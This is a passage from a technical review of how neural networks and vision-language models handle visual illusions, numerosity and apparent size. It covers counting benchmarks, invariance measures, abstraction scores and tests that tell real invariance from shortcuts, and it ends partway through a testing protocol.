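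| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 lost 87 points when the illusion was altered but only 44 when the control was. The researchers conclude that its memory of the famous figure overrode what was in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did badly on altered images with or without the illusion, so its main problem was probably seeing or comparing the targets. Failure on altered illusions can therefore have different causes in different models.

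GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the researchers made the alterations stronger, and so easier for people to notice. A larger difference should be easier to detect, so something other than familiarity with illusions must also have affected its answers.

Sun, Li and colleagues also instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the targets carefully. With this instruction, GPT-5's accuracy on size illusions rose by 64 points on the altered images and fell by 84 points on the originals. The researchers interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. But a model that simply changed its usual answer from "same" to "different" would show much the same pattern, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-5 began to compare the targets.

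### Newer models and redrawn illusions

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a normal version, a version with the surrounding elements reversed, and a control without them. In the reversed Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the large and small surrounding circles swap places, so the illusion should make the other central circle look larger.

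When Watanabe asked which target was actually larger, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with its "thinking" setting on, which let it reason before answering, and 13% with the setting off. When asked which target looked larger, both models often gave the illusory answer, even after Watanabe told them that the targets were equal, much as people still see an illusion after measuring it.

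The reversed figures test whether these answers depend on the picture. A model that always chose the left circle would pick the illusory side in half of the images. For the Ebbinghaus figure, Sonnet almost always chose the illusory side whenever it named a side. Haiku chose it almost as often with thinking, but close to 50% of the time without thinking when asked the neutral question. For the Ponzo figure, Sonnet chose the illusory side about 50% of the time, so it showed no sign of the illusion that researchers most often link to inferred depth.

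Sonnet's Ebbinghaus answers therefore depended on the arrangement of the circles and not merely on the figure's name. But a model could still give these answers by detecting which circle has small neighbours and recalling that such circles look larger to people. Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot rule this out. Familiarity clearly affected some other answers. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards so that people would see no triangle, the models still reported one in 90 to 100% of cases.

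The correct answers about actual size are also less conclusive than they seem, because the targets were equal in every size illusion, making "same" both the correct answer and the textbook answer. Both models could usually detect a real difference of 10%, but Watanabe included such differences only in the controls. Testing these newer models on an Ebbinghaus figure with unequal central circles, like those of Vo and colleagues, would show whether they compare the central circles when the familiar surrounding circles are present.

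Biscione and colleagues provide a way to test for size processing without asking the model a question. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, a researcher trains a small decoder to estimate the size of the central circle from a network's internal activity, using pictures in which the parts of the illusion are scrambled, and then applies it to the intact figure. If the estimate shifts in the direction of the human illusion, the surrounding circles have affected how the network represents size. The researcher can also compare the amount of the shift with the size of the illusion in people. Having learned the textbook answer would not be enough for a network to produce the same amount.

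## Telling number from size in dot displays

When a network judges how many dots a picture contains, number is the target property and the apparent size of the dots is a nuisance property. The two are hard to separate because adding dots increases their total area unless the dots shrink, and packs them closer together unless they spread over a wider region. A response that seems to track number may therefore depend on area, dot size or spacing instead.

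### Why one set of pictures is not enough

The total area A of a group of equal dots is their number N multiplied by the area a of each dot:

A = N × a

Suppose one picture has 4 dots of 100 pixels each, or 400 pixels in total, and another has 8 dots. If the dots stay the same size, the total area doubles to 800 pixels. If the total area stays at 400 pixels, each dot has to shrink to 50. A picture of 8 dots can't match the first picture in both dot size and total area, because any two of number, dot size and total area determine the third.

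Spacing has the same problem. In a region of 8,000 pixels, 4 dots have 2,000 pixels of space each, and 8 dots have 1,000 each. Keeping the space per dot at 2,000 pixels would require a region of 16,000 pixels for the 8 dots.

Total edge length is a less obvious cue. It rises with number even when total area is fixed, because a dot's circumference is proportional to the square root of its area. For example, 8 dots of 50 pixels each have about 1.4 times the total edge length of 4 dots of 100 pixels each.

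Researchers usually make several sets of pictures, each holding different properties constant, and look for responses that depend on number in the same way in all of them. Park and Huber (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, instead vary number, size and spacing as three independent dimensions. They can do this because they define "size" as the area of one dot multiplied by the total area of all the dots. If number doubles from 4 to 8 while this product stays constant, each dot's area shrinks from 100 to 71 pixels and the total area grows from 400 to 566. Changing the number of dots always changes at least one of these areas, and this method splits the change between them.

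### The dispute over number neurons

Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of items, and more weakly to numbers further from it. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported similar units in a convolutional network trained only to recognise objects in photographs.

The network was shown 336 pictures in three sets. Each set had seven pictures for each of 16 numbers from 1 to 30. The first set had dots of random size and spacing. The second kept the total area and density of the dots the same for every number. The third used various shapes and kept the area of the region enclosing them the same.

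The researchers counted a unit as number-selective if its average response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) but not between the three sets of pictures, and if the effect of number was similar across the sets. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria. Their response curves closely resembled those of the monkey neurons.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that 336 pictures were far too few to assess so many units. When they repeated the analysis with 20 pictures of each number in each set instead of seven, only about 2% of the units passed, and with 80 none did. They also ran the original analysis on an untrained network with random weights. In that network, 12.8% of the units passed, more than in the trained one, and their curves also looked like those of monkey neurons. Zhang and Wu considered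 this result absurd and concluded that the original claim was wrong.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the original result. If the units' responses were unrelated to number and picture set, about 1% of them, or roughly 370, would pass. Nasr and colleagues found almost ten times as many.

Another likely cause of the decline with more pictures is that a unit passes only if it shows no significant difference between the sets, and a larger sample makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a unit's responses have a standard deviation of 1, and its average response differs by 0.2 between two sets. With 7 pictures of each number, or 112 per set, that difference is 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant, so the unit can pass. With 80 pictures of each number, or 1,280 per set, the same difference is about 5 standard errors, and the unit fails.

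The fall to zero therefore probably means that no unit responded to number alone, though some may have responded to number along with other features. This still counts against the claim that the network contains abstract number detectors. Units can also meet the criterion with a large sample. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to label the number of dots, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 pictures of each number in each set.

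A later study supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), Nasr and Nieder used 600 pictures of 0 to 4 dots, with 40 pictures of each number per set, and 10.5% of the units passed. Zhang and Wu found 2% with 20 pictures, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Nasr and Nieder used a much smaller range of numbers and their pictures differed in other ways.

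Nasr and Nieder also trained a classifier to judge, from the number-selective units alone, whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 79.3% on pictures with constant total area and density, and 80.3% on pictures with varied shapes. A classifier can reach this accuracy even if every unit is slightly sensitive to size, because it can combine units whose biases cancel out.

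### Number-selective units without training

Nasr and Nieder also found number-selective units in an untrained network. These made up 16.9% of the total, but their average responses varied much more than in the trained network, with a standard error of 0.35 compared with 0.043. Training on objects may therefore make responses to number more consistent without being necessary for those responses to arise.

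Other researchers accept the number-selective units in untrained networks as genuine. Gwangsu Kim, Jaeson Jang and colleagues reported them in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), and their university, KAIST in South Korea, presents the finding as evidence that innate cognitive functions can arise without learning. Zhang and Wu had used the same kind of result to argue that the analysis must be faulty.

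Random weights can easily produce units that respond most to a particular number. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, such a unit can arise when it adds the activity of units that respond more as the number increases and units that respond less as it increases. In the example below, the combined unit adds its two inputs and subtracts a threshold of 6. It responds most to 4 dots, although neither input does.

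| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising input | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Falling input | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined unit | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The rising input could be responding to total edge length, so a peak at 4 does not by itself show that the unit responds to number.

Whether such a unit counts as innate knowledge of number depends on what "innate" means. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, distinguish innate representations, which genes would specify directly, from an innate architecture that makes number easy to extract or learn. The first layer of their network had fixed filters similar to those in the early visual system, and the second started with random weights. Before the second layer was trained, a readout that had learned to choose the group with more objects had a Weber fraction of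 about 0.35, meaning roughly that two groups had to differ in number by 35% for it to tell them apart reliably. After the second layer had learned from unlabelled pictures of groups of objects, the Weber fraction fell to 0.20, and area and similar cues had less influence on the choice.

This supports an innate architecture rather than innate number detectors, at least for simple displays. Learning may matter more in ordinary scenes. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that a trained AlexNet represented number differently from an untrained network, perhaps because it had learned to separate objects from their backgrounds.

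### How normalisation can remove the effect of size

In large networks with random weights, it is unclear which part of the architecture produces the response to number, so Park and Huber built a much simpler model with a single layer and no training. Its centre-surround filters add up the brightness in a small central area and subtract the brightness around it, so each responds best to a spot about as large as its centre. The model applies filters of six sizes at every position and sets negative responses to zero.

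The sum of these responses depended about equally on number and size, as total area does, but hardly on spacing. When dots move apart, small filters respond more because fewer neighbouring dots fall in their surrounds, but large filters respond less, by about as much, because fewer dots fall in their centres.

To remove the effect of size, the model uses divisive normalisation, which divides each filter's response by the activity around it. With the settings in the main simulations, the normalised response is

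R = D² / (1 + Σ ηD²)

Here D is a filter's original response. The sum covers all filters, including the filter itself, and the weight η falls from 1 towards 0 with distance.

Suppose a small dot activates one filter with a strength of 4, and a large dot activates three filters at the same place, each with a strength of 4. Before normalisation, the responses total 4 and 12. After normalisation, the small dot's filter gives 16/(1 + 16) = 0.94. Each of the large dot's filters gives 16/(1 + 48) = 0.33, for a total of 0.98, so the large dot now produces almost the same response as the small one. Two small dots far apart produce 0.94 each, or 1.88 together, because neither reduces the other's response.

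Park and Huber tested the model on pictures of 5 to 20 dots, with dot diameters from 9 to 18 pixels. They measured how steeply the total response rose along each dimension, relative to its average level. The slope was 0.577 for number, 0.065 for size and 0.032 for spacing, so number had about nine times as much effect as size.

The model also makes some of the same mistakes as people, which is better evidence for this mechanism than a response that barely changes with size. People underestimate the number of dots when the dots are grouped, irregularly spaced or of mixed sizes. The model's response fell by 3% for dots grouped in pairs, 6% for irregular spacing and up to 5.9% for mixed sizes. Without normalisation, these reductions disappeared or reversed.

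However, the response is not fully invariant to size. When the dots were tiny and densely packed, it was less sensitive to number and moderately sensitive to size and spacing. The model would also need a later stage to turn its total activity into an answer such as "seven".

### Networks trained to count circles

A network trained to count may not be able to count objects of new sizes and shapes. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, trained a convolutional network to label pictures of 1 to 6 white circles on a black background. The circles varied in size, and their total area gave no information about their number. The network was almost perfect on new pictures of the same kind. The table shows its accuracy on other kinds of picture, where guessing would give 17%.

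| Test pictures | 1 object | 4 objects | 6 objects | Average, 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 50% more variation in size | 100% | 96% | 55% | 86% |
| Squares | 88% | 69% | 98% | 76% |
| Triangles | 33% | 29% | 93% | 45% |
| Black circles on white | 16% | 67% | 25% | 42% |
| White rings | 0% | 10% | 99% | 22% |

The high accuracy for six triangles and six rings is misleading, because the network overestimated the number of these objects and six was the highest answer it could give.

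Edges may explain much of the overestimation. If P is the total length of the edges and A the total area, then for N equal circles

P² / (4πA) = N

A network could therefore work out the number of equal circles from two totals without separating one circle from another, even though it could not do so from total area alone. The same calculation gives 1.27 for one square and 1.65 for one equilateral triangle. The network usually labelled one square as 1, but labelled one triangle as 2 in 67% of the pictures. It can't have used exactly this formula, because three triangles would give about 5 and it usually answered 4. But it probably relied on some feature of the edges that relates to number differently for triangles than for circles.

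Wu and colleagues recognised that edge length could be a cue. They trained another network on the outlines of objects with many shapes, scaled so that total edge length had almost the same distribution for every number. On new outlines prepared in the same way, the network was 79% to 100% accurate, depending on the number. The earlier failures therefore don't show that convolutional networks can't count varied shapes, although in this case software had already extracted the outlines.

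Zhang and Wu found a similar weakness in their counting network, which had 16 possible answers from 1 to 30. When dot sizes varied by 50% more than in training, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%, with most of the errors on numbers above 4. Most units in this network had passed the test for number selectivity, but the test showed only that their responses were similar across the three sets of pictures, not that the network would be accurate on dot sizes outside those sets.

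### Counting in current vision-language models

The better vision-language models no longer fail when the objects change shape or when their total area does not increase with their number, but many still miscount larger groups.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in *NumerosityVLM* on 10,800 computer-generated pictures of 1 to 100 objects. The objects were apples, butterflies or human figures, which the researchers also replaced with plain silhouettes and then with dots. The models had to choose from 12 possible numbers, so guessing would be correct about 8% of the time. Four models did much better than the other three.

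| Pictures | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Objects of fixed size | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Fixed total area | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Objects confined to a fixed outline | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Silhouettes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Grey dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

When total area is fixed, a model that relied only on total area would give the same answer for every picture and do no better than guessing. The stronger models clearly did not rely only on area. Their slight improvement doesn't show that they ignore object size, though, because the objects in these pictures were larger and probably easier to see. In a picture of four objects, each covered 250 × 250 pixels instead of 50 × 50. The objects were the same size in both conditions only when there were 100 of them.

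The stronger models averaged 95% for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 20 and 52% for larger groups. Even these results may overstate their ability to count, because the options above 20 were only 29, 46, 74 and 100. A rough estimate would often be enough to choose between them.

Fu and colleagues also trained linear readouts on the models' internal activity and could identify the number of objects from early layers of the vision component, even in weak models. They suggest that the weaker models fail mainly in the language component. But the readouts learned from coloured dots of a fixed size, so total area was enough to identify the number. Showing that these layers represent number would require the readouts to work also on pictures with a fixed total area.

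Newer models vary widely in how far they can count. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, asked nine models for the exact number of black dots on a white background. They defined a model's counting range as the largest number up to which its smoothed accuracy stayed at 80% or above. They also tested the models on photographs containing 8 to 80 objects. The table gives the results for six of the nine models.

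| Model | Counting range, dots | 95% interval for range | Exact answers, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100 to 200 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 50 to 200 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 6 to 50 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 3 to 12 | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 6 to 15 | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 3 to 20 | 22% |

All the dots in the main test were the same size, so total area rose with number. The best models probably did not rely on area, because 149 and 150 dots differ in area by only 0.7%. A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that they can track individual objects. Jia and colleagues let the models place numbered tags on the objects, then secretly removed one tag. Gemini 3.7 Flash put a tag back on that object in 84% of the trials.

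These models may also solve the task differently from the networks of 2018, which had to answer after a single pass through their layers. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced about 3,100 tokens (pieces of text) of hidden reasoning before answering a question about 150 dots, so it may have counted them step by step.

Less capable models can be inconsistent even when area, size and spacing stay the same. Mirroring a picture changes none of these, yet Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same count for a picture and its mirror image only 36% of the time. Some of this inconsistency is probably random variation between runs, because when Jia and colleagues had the model tag and count the same dots twice in the same order, its two answers agreed only 65% of the time.

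## Tests that separate invariance from shortcuts

Any of the four mechanisms can keep a gradient over size flat, but they predict different results on other tests. The table gives the predicted accuracy when the size changes, assuming that one mechanism acts alone and that the shortcut is the background (road for cars, water for boats). A dagger (†) marks a prediction shared by at least one other mechanism in the same column.

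| Mechanism | Low-level baseline | Aligned test | Decorrelated test | Conflict test | Held-out category test | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance between images | Baseline does as well | High† | High† | High† | Falls with distance from the trained size | Falls with distance from the trained pairings |
| Built-in invariance | Baseline does worse† | High† | High† | High† | High† | High† |
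| Learned invariance | Baseline does worse† | High† | High† | High† | High† | High† |
| Shortcut | Baseline does worse† | High† | Near chance | Below chance | High† | High† |

The aligned test can't distinguish the mechanisms, but it is the baseline for the decorrelated and conflict tests. An accuracy of 80% on the decorrelated test suggests a shortcut if accuracy on the aligned test is 95%, but not if it is 81%. Researchers need to run all three tests at every size, because a network may rely on the background only when the size is unfamiliar.

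Some of the predictions depend on the images and the training set. A pixel readout probably can't detect a road, but it could detect a white patch in a fixed corner, and would then do as well as a network that used the patch. Learned invariance leads to high accuracy in the last two columns only if training included enough categories, or enough pairings of category and size. Resemblance to the training images fails there when the sizes are far apart, because a small boat may look more like the small cars in the training set than like the large boats.

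A model that relies on a background shortcut scores high in the last two columns only while the background still matches the label. If these tests also use backgrounds that are uncorrelated with the label, the model's predicted accuracy drops to chance.

The predictions in the table are the same for built-in and learned invariance. To distinguish them, a researcher can retrain the network on objects of a single size. Jansson and Lindeberg's scale-channel networks still generalised to other sizes after such training, whereas a network that learns invariance from examples would have no variation in size to learn it from.

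### Held-out combinations

In a test of held-out combinations, unlike a held-out category test, the training set includes every category and every viewpoint, but not every pairing of the two. For example, the training images might show a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and the network must then recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, ran this test on several sets of images. One set contains photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, each seen from six directions, so the pairings form a grid of 36 cells. The researchers held out six cells, one in each row and column, and trained networks on increasing numbers of the other 30. Every training set had 70,000 images in total, so any improvement from adding cells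 can't come from having more images.

The networks had to classify both the vehicle and the direction. The researchers combined the two accuracies as a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so a network that is 90% accurate on vehicles and 40% accurate on directions scores 60%.

With more pairings in training, this score rose substantially on the held-out cells but fell somewhat on new images from the trained cells. Madan and colleagues found the same pattern with computer-drawn cars in city streets and with handwritten digits at nine positions or nine sizes. Accuracy for category or viewpoint alone did not always rise steadily, which they attribute to the random choice of cells.

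Adding cells also makes training more likely to include a direction close to the missing one, so resemblance could explain the improvement. To check this, the researchers started with the directions closest to the held-out ones and then added more distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out cells still rose, even though the training images became less similar to the test images.

Built-in invariance mattered for at least one transformation. When the researchers removed the step at the end of ResNet-18 that averages each feature over all positions, accuracy on digits in held-out positions dropped to the baseline level, so training on many pairings was not enough by itself.

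Part of the improvement may come from weakening a shortcut. With 18 of the 36 cells in training, each direction appears with only three of the six vehicles, so a network can use the direction as a clue to the vehicle, much as Jang and colleagues' networks did with upside-down faces. For a held-out cell, the direction always suggests the wrong vehicles. With 30 cells, the direction rules out only one vehicle, so it is a much less useful clue in training. The experiments do not separate this effect from the learning of invariance.

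The architecture also made a large difference. Madan and colleagues compared a shared network, which used the same convolutional layers for category and viewpoint, with two separate networks, one for each task. On trained pairings, the shared network did as well or slightly better. On held-out pairings, the separate networks did much better, even with an eighth as many units. Testing only trained pairings would not have revealed this advantage.

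The researchers explain this advantage by specialisation. A network that only has to name the category can develop units that respond to one category from any viewpoint, because it doesn't need to preserve information about viewpoint. To measure specialisation, they averaged each unit's activity over the images in each cell and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. If â is a unit's average activity for the category it responds to most, and ā is its average for the others, its selectivity is

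S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

The unit's invariance, I, is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest activity across viewpoints of its preferred category. Its specialisation score is √(S × I).

Suppose a unit has activities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 for a Thunderbird seen from three directions, and an average activity of 0.1 for other cars. Its selectivity is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8 and its invariance is also 0.8, so it scores 0.8. A unit that responds only to a Thunderbird seen from the front has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so it scores 0.

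Specialisation scores rose with the number of pairings in training. Both specialisation and accuracy on the held-out pairings were higher in the separate networks. This is a correlation, so specialisation may cause the better accuracy or merely accompany it.

### Measuring invariance in single units

An earlier measure of invariance treats each unit as a detector of some feature. To apply it, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, first set a threshold for each unit so that its activity exceeds the threshold for 1% of random images. They describe the unit as "firing" on those images. They then find the images that activate the unit most strongly, transform them slightly, and count how often the unit still fires. The unit's score is

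L/G

where L is the share of transformed images on which it fires and G is its firing rate on random images. A unit that fires on 40% of the transformed images scores 0.40/0.01 = 40, and the highest possible score is 100. Dividing by G prevents a unit from scoring well just because it is always active. If a unit fires on every image, L and G are both 1, so its score is only 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues score a whole layer by averaging only its highest-scoring units. Different groups of units may be invariant to different transformations, and a layer with a few rotation-invariant units can be useful even if the rest respond to rotation. But the result depends on how many units the researcher chooses to include.

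Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, avoid thresholds by using variances. For each unit, they make a table of its activity with one row per image and one column per transformation. Here is a small example:

| Image | Half size | Original size | Double size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Boat | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The variance along each row is 1, so the average over the rows, called the transformation variance, is also 1. The variance down each column is 18, so the average over the columns, called the sample variance, is 18. The normalised variance is the transformation variance divided by the sample variance, 1/18, or about 0.06. A value of 0 means complete invariance, and a value of 1 means that resizing an image changes the unit's activity about as much as replacing it with another image.

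Quiroga and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with different amounts of augmentation. The normalised variance fell as augmentation increased, mostly in the final, fully connected layers. The firing-rate score often indicated less invariance in the networks trained with augmentation, and Quiroga and colleagues consider this a fault of the score.

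The comparison may be unfair to the firing-rate score because it departs from the original method, which might have given a different result. Quiroga and colleagues' formula for L averages over all images, not only those that activate the unit most strongly, and they estimated the thresholds from a bell curve instead of by counting.

A unit that never responds has a transformation variance of 0, just like a perfectly invariant unit. Its sample variance is also 0, so its normalised variance, the ratio of the two, is undefined. Quiroga and colleagues set it to 1 by convention. Suppose 40 of a layer's 100 units never respond, and the other 60 have a normalised variance of 0.1. The layer's average is 0.46 with this convention, 0.06 if inactive units count as invariant, and 0.10 if the researcher excludes them. Excluding them is probably clearest, as long as the researcher also reports how many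 there were.

Neither measure shows what a unit detects. A unit that responds to asphalt may be just as invariant to size as one that responds to cars, so a network that relies on the road could score very well.

### Testing a readout in another condition

A layer can also represent a category reliably even when its individual units are not invariant, because changes in one unit may cancel changes in another. Cross-condition generalisation tests the units together by training a linear readout on the layer's activity in one condition and testing it in another. For example, a researcher might train the readout to tell cars from boats when they are 100 pixels long and test it when they are 50 pixels long.

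If a readout trained on images at 100 pixels also works at 50, the layer separates cars from boats in at least partly the same way at both sizes. Training and testing the readout at 50 pixels would show only that the layer separates small cars from small boats in some way.

Neuroscientists use this method to study the brain. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from 726 neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, while 21 people steered a circle across a screen to catch moving prey. Readouts trained to locate one of the moving figures also worked for others, yet the patterns of activity for different figures were nearly independent. Ten patterns accounted for 70.7% of the variation in the neurons' responses to the person's own position, but only 12.4% of the variation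 in their responses to the position of the prey that the person went on to catch. Successful transfer therefore does not mean that a network or brain represents something identically in both conditions.

A readout can also use the same shortcut in both conditions. If the cars are on roads at both sizes, the readout can learn to detect roads at 100 pixels and still be accurate at 50, even if the layer contains no information about the shape of a car. To prevent this, the researcher can show every object on every background equally often in both conditions.

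### The abstraction score

Transfer depends on whether the difference between two categories points in the same direction in both conditions. The abstraction score measures this directly. It is the cosine of the angle between a property's direction in one context and its direction in another, as Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, define it in a theoretical paper from July 2026. Suppose a layer has two units, and their average activities are as follows:

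| Size | Car | Boat | Car minus boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Small | (2, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |

The abstraction score for the difference between cars and boats is

α = (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 6/10 = 0.6

A score of 1 means the difference points in the same direction at both sizes, and a score of 0 means the two directions are at right angles.

Yang and colleagues also show how the score affects a readout. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, a readout that uses the direction from one condition has an error rate in the other of about

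Φ(−αd/2σ)

Here d is the length of the difference in the new condition, σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the readout's direction, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. In the example, d is √10, or 3.16. If σ is 1, a readout trained on large objects misclassifies about 17% of small ones, compared with 6% if α were 1.

Transfer can still be good with a low score if the noise is small. With α = 0.2 and d/σ = 20, the error rate is about 2%. This might help explain how readouts transferred between nearly independent patterns in the hippocampus.

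The formula assumes that the researcher moves the readout's threshold to the midpoint between small cars and small boats, but a network's own classifier can't make that adjustment. A readout with weights of 3 and 1 gives the average large car 18 and the average large boat 8, so a threshold of 13 separates them. It gives the small car 10 and the small boat 4, so the same threshold would label both as boats. Even an abstraction score of 1 would not rule out this failure, because a shift that affects both categories equally doesn't change the cosine.

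### How the score changes during training

Yang and colleagues analysed a linear network with one hidden layer to calculate how abstraction develops. The network learns about two properties with two values each, such as category (car or boat) and size (large or small). They assume the final layer is always optimal for the current hidden layer.

Their solution depends on how consistent each difference is. In the example, the car–boat difference is (3, 1) for large objects and (1, 3) for small ones. The consistent part is the average of the two, (2, 2), which has a squared length of 8. The inconsistent part is half the difference between them, (1, −1), which has a squared length of 2. The ratio of inconsistent to consistent is ν = 2/8 = 0.25, and the abstraction score follows from it:

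α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν) = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6

By the end of training, the ratio in the hidden layer approaches √(νₓν_y), where νₓ is the ratio in the input images and ν_y is the ratio in the outputs the network is trained to produce. If νₓ is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.01, the hidden layer's ratio approaches 0.05 and its abstraction score approaches 0.90. If the labels distinguish cars from boats in exactly the same way at every size, ν_y is 0 and the score approaches 1.

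When νₓν_y and the final abstraction score are both below 1, a score that starts too low rises past its final value and later falls back. Smaller starting weights lead to a higher peak. With very small weights, the score can stay close to 1 for so long that a researcher might mistake the peak for the final result. Two networks with the same design and training images can therefore have different abstraction scores if they started with different weights or stopped training at different times.

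In deeper linear networks, the score is higher in later layers if the labels are more consistent than the images. But nonlinear units weaken abstraction. In very wide networks with ReLU units, the nonlinear step never moves the score further from zero. Perfectly consistent labels no longer guarantee a final score of 1 if the images are too inconsistent.

Yang and colleagues tested some of these predictions in small convolutional networks that learned the shape and colour of computer-drawn objects. Across 20 training runs, the peak score was lower when the starting weights were larger, and the final score was higher in deeper networks. They also removed a nonlinear step in Gemma 4, a language model, and measured the directions linking words in one language to their translations in another. The abstraction score rose for all 18 language pairs, but the readouts' average accuracy on new words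 rose by only about 1 percentage point.

### Whether the network uses the property

A readout can show that a layer contains information about a property, but not that later layers use it. Suppose a layer has two units. The first outputs 1 for cars and −1 for boats, and the second outputs 1 for large objects and −1 for small ones. A readout can decode size perfectly from this layer. But if the network calculates its score for "car" by multiplying the first unit's output by 2 and the second's by 0, size has no effect on that score.

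A researcher can test whether a network uses size by changing the layer's activity and measuring the effect on the output. For a small car, the researcher could raise the size unit from −1 to 1 and leave the category unit alone. If the output weights are 2 for category and 0 for size, the score for "car" stays at 2. If they are 2 and 1, the score rises from 1 to 3, so the network does use size. This second network would still label large and small cars and boats correctly, so accuracy alone would not reveal its use of size.

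In a real network, a property such as size usually affects many units. The researcher can estimate the direction for size by subtracting the average activity for small objects from the average for large ones, then shift the activity along that direction and let the later layers run as usual. She can test for a shortcut in the same way, by taking the activity for a car on water and replacing its component along the road–water direction with the component from a car on a road. If the probability of "car" rises, the network uses something that distinguishes the two backgrounds.

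Interventions can mislead too. A large shift may produce activity that no real image would cause, and the output may change for that reason alone. A shift of the same length in a random direction is a useful control. The estimated direction can also mix two properties. If the cars were always on roads in the images used to estimate the direction for "car", that direction includes the road, and a shift along it changes both. When an intervention has no effect, the network may still use the property, because another group of units may carry the same information.

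An intervention also has to measure the right effect. Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinear step in Gemma 4 and measured how well a readout worked afterwards. That shows how the step affects the information in the layer, but not whether the model uses that information in its answers.

### New combinations without the intended features

A network can do very well on held-out combinations without representing the properties that define them. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) built such a network in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*. It received a 32 × 32 pixel image of a coloured object and a code for one of two actions, and had to draw the result. The two actions moved the object five pixels in different directions in the Translate task, and turned it by 90 or 180 degrees in the Rotate task.

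Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations, and the researchers used four for training. Three of the others differed from the nearest training combination in one property, and the last differed in two. All five networks in the study learned the trained combinations in Translate, but their results on the new ones varied widely:

| Network | New combinations, one property different | New combination, two properties different |
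|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 10% at most | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 10% at most | 0% |
| Transformer | About 40% | 0% |
| Pixel-copying network | About 80% | Slightly lower |
| Pixel-copying network that favours rows and columns | 100% | 100% |

The final layer of the network in the last row chooses which input pixel to copy to each place in the output, so Dimitriadis and Samothrakis could see how it worked. It copied whole rows and columns of pixels, without treating the object's pixels as a unit. They had designed it to favour such copying. A researcher who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the network had learned about shapes, colours and movements and could combine them freely. In Rotate, where moving rows and columns helps much less, it solved only part of the easier test. The researchers concluded that no network had generalised.

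Copying rows and columns moves an object correctly. It also explains the success on new combinations, because a network that copies pixels never has to represent "red" or "square", so a red square is no harder for it than any other object. The combinations were new only in terms of the researchers' categories, since the network performed the same operation on every object.

The pictures of the copying layer don't rule out object features in earlier layers, and the researchers tried only a few settings for each network. Still, the contrast between the two tasks shows the value of a second test that the suspected method should fail.

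### A protocol for apparent size

The following steps combine these tests for a classifier that should ignore apparent size.

1. Choose the range of sizes from the intended use, and measure them in the image that reaches the network. Space them evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example at 50, 71, 100, 141 and 200 pixels. Stop before the edge of the image cuts off part of the object. Quiroga and colleagues enlarged their images by at most 1.25 times for this reason.

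2. Make all the sizes by shrinking larger originals. Use the same software and file format throughout, including at the training size.

3. Before training, decide which categories will appear at only one size and which pairings of category and size to leave out. Leave a wide gap around each missing size, but otherwise include as many pairings as possible.

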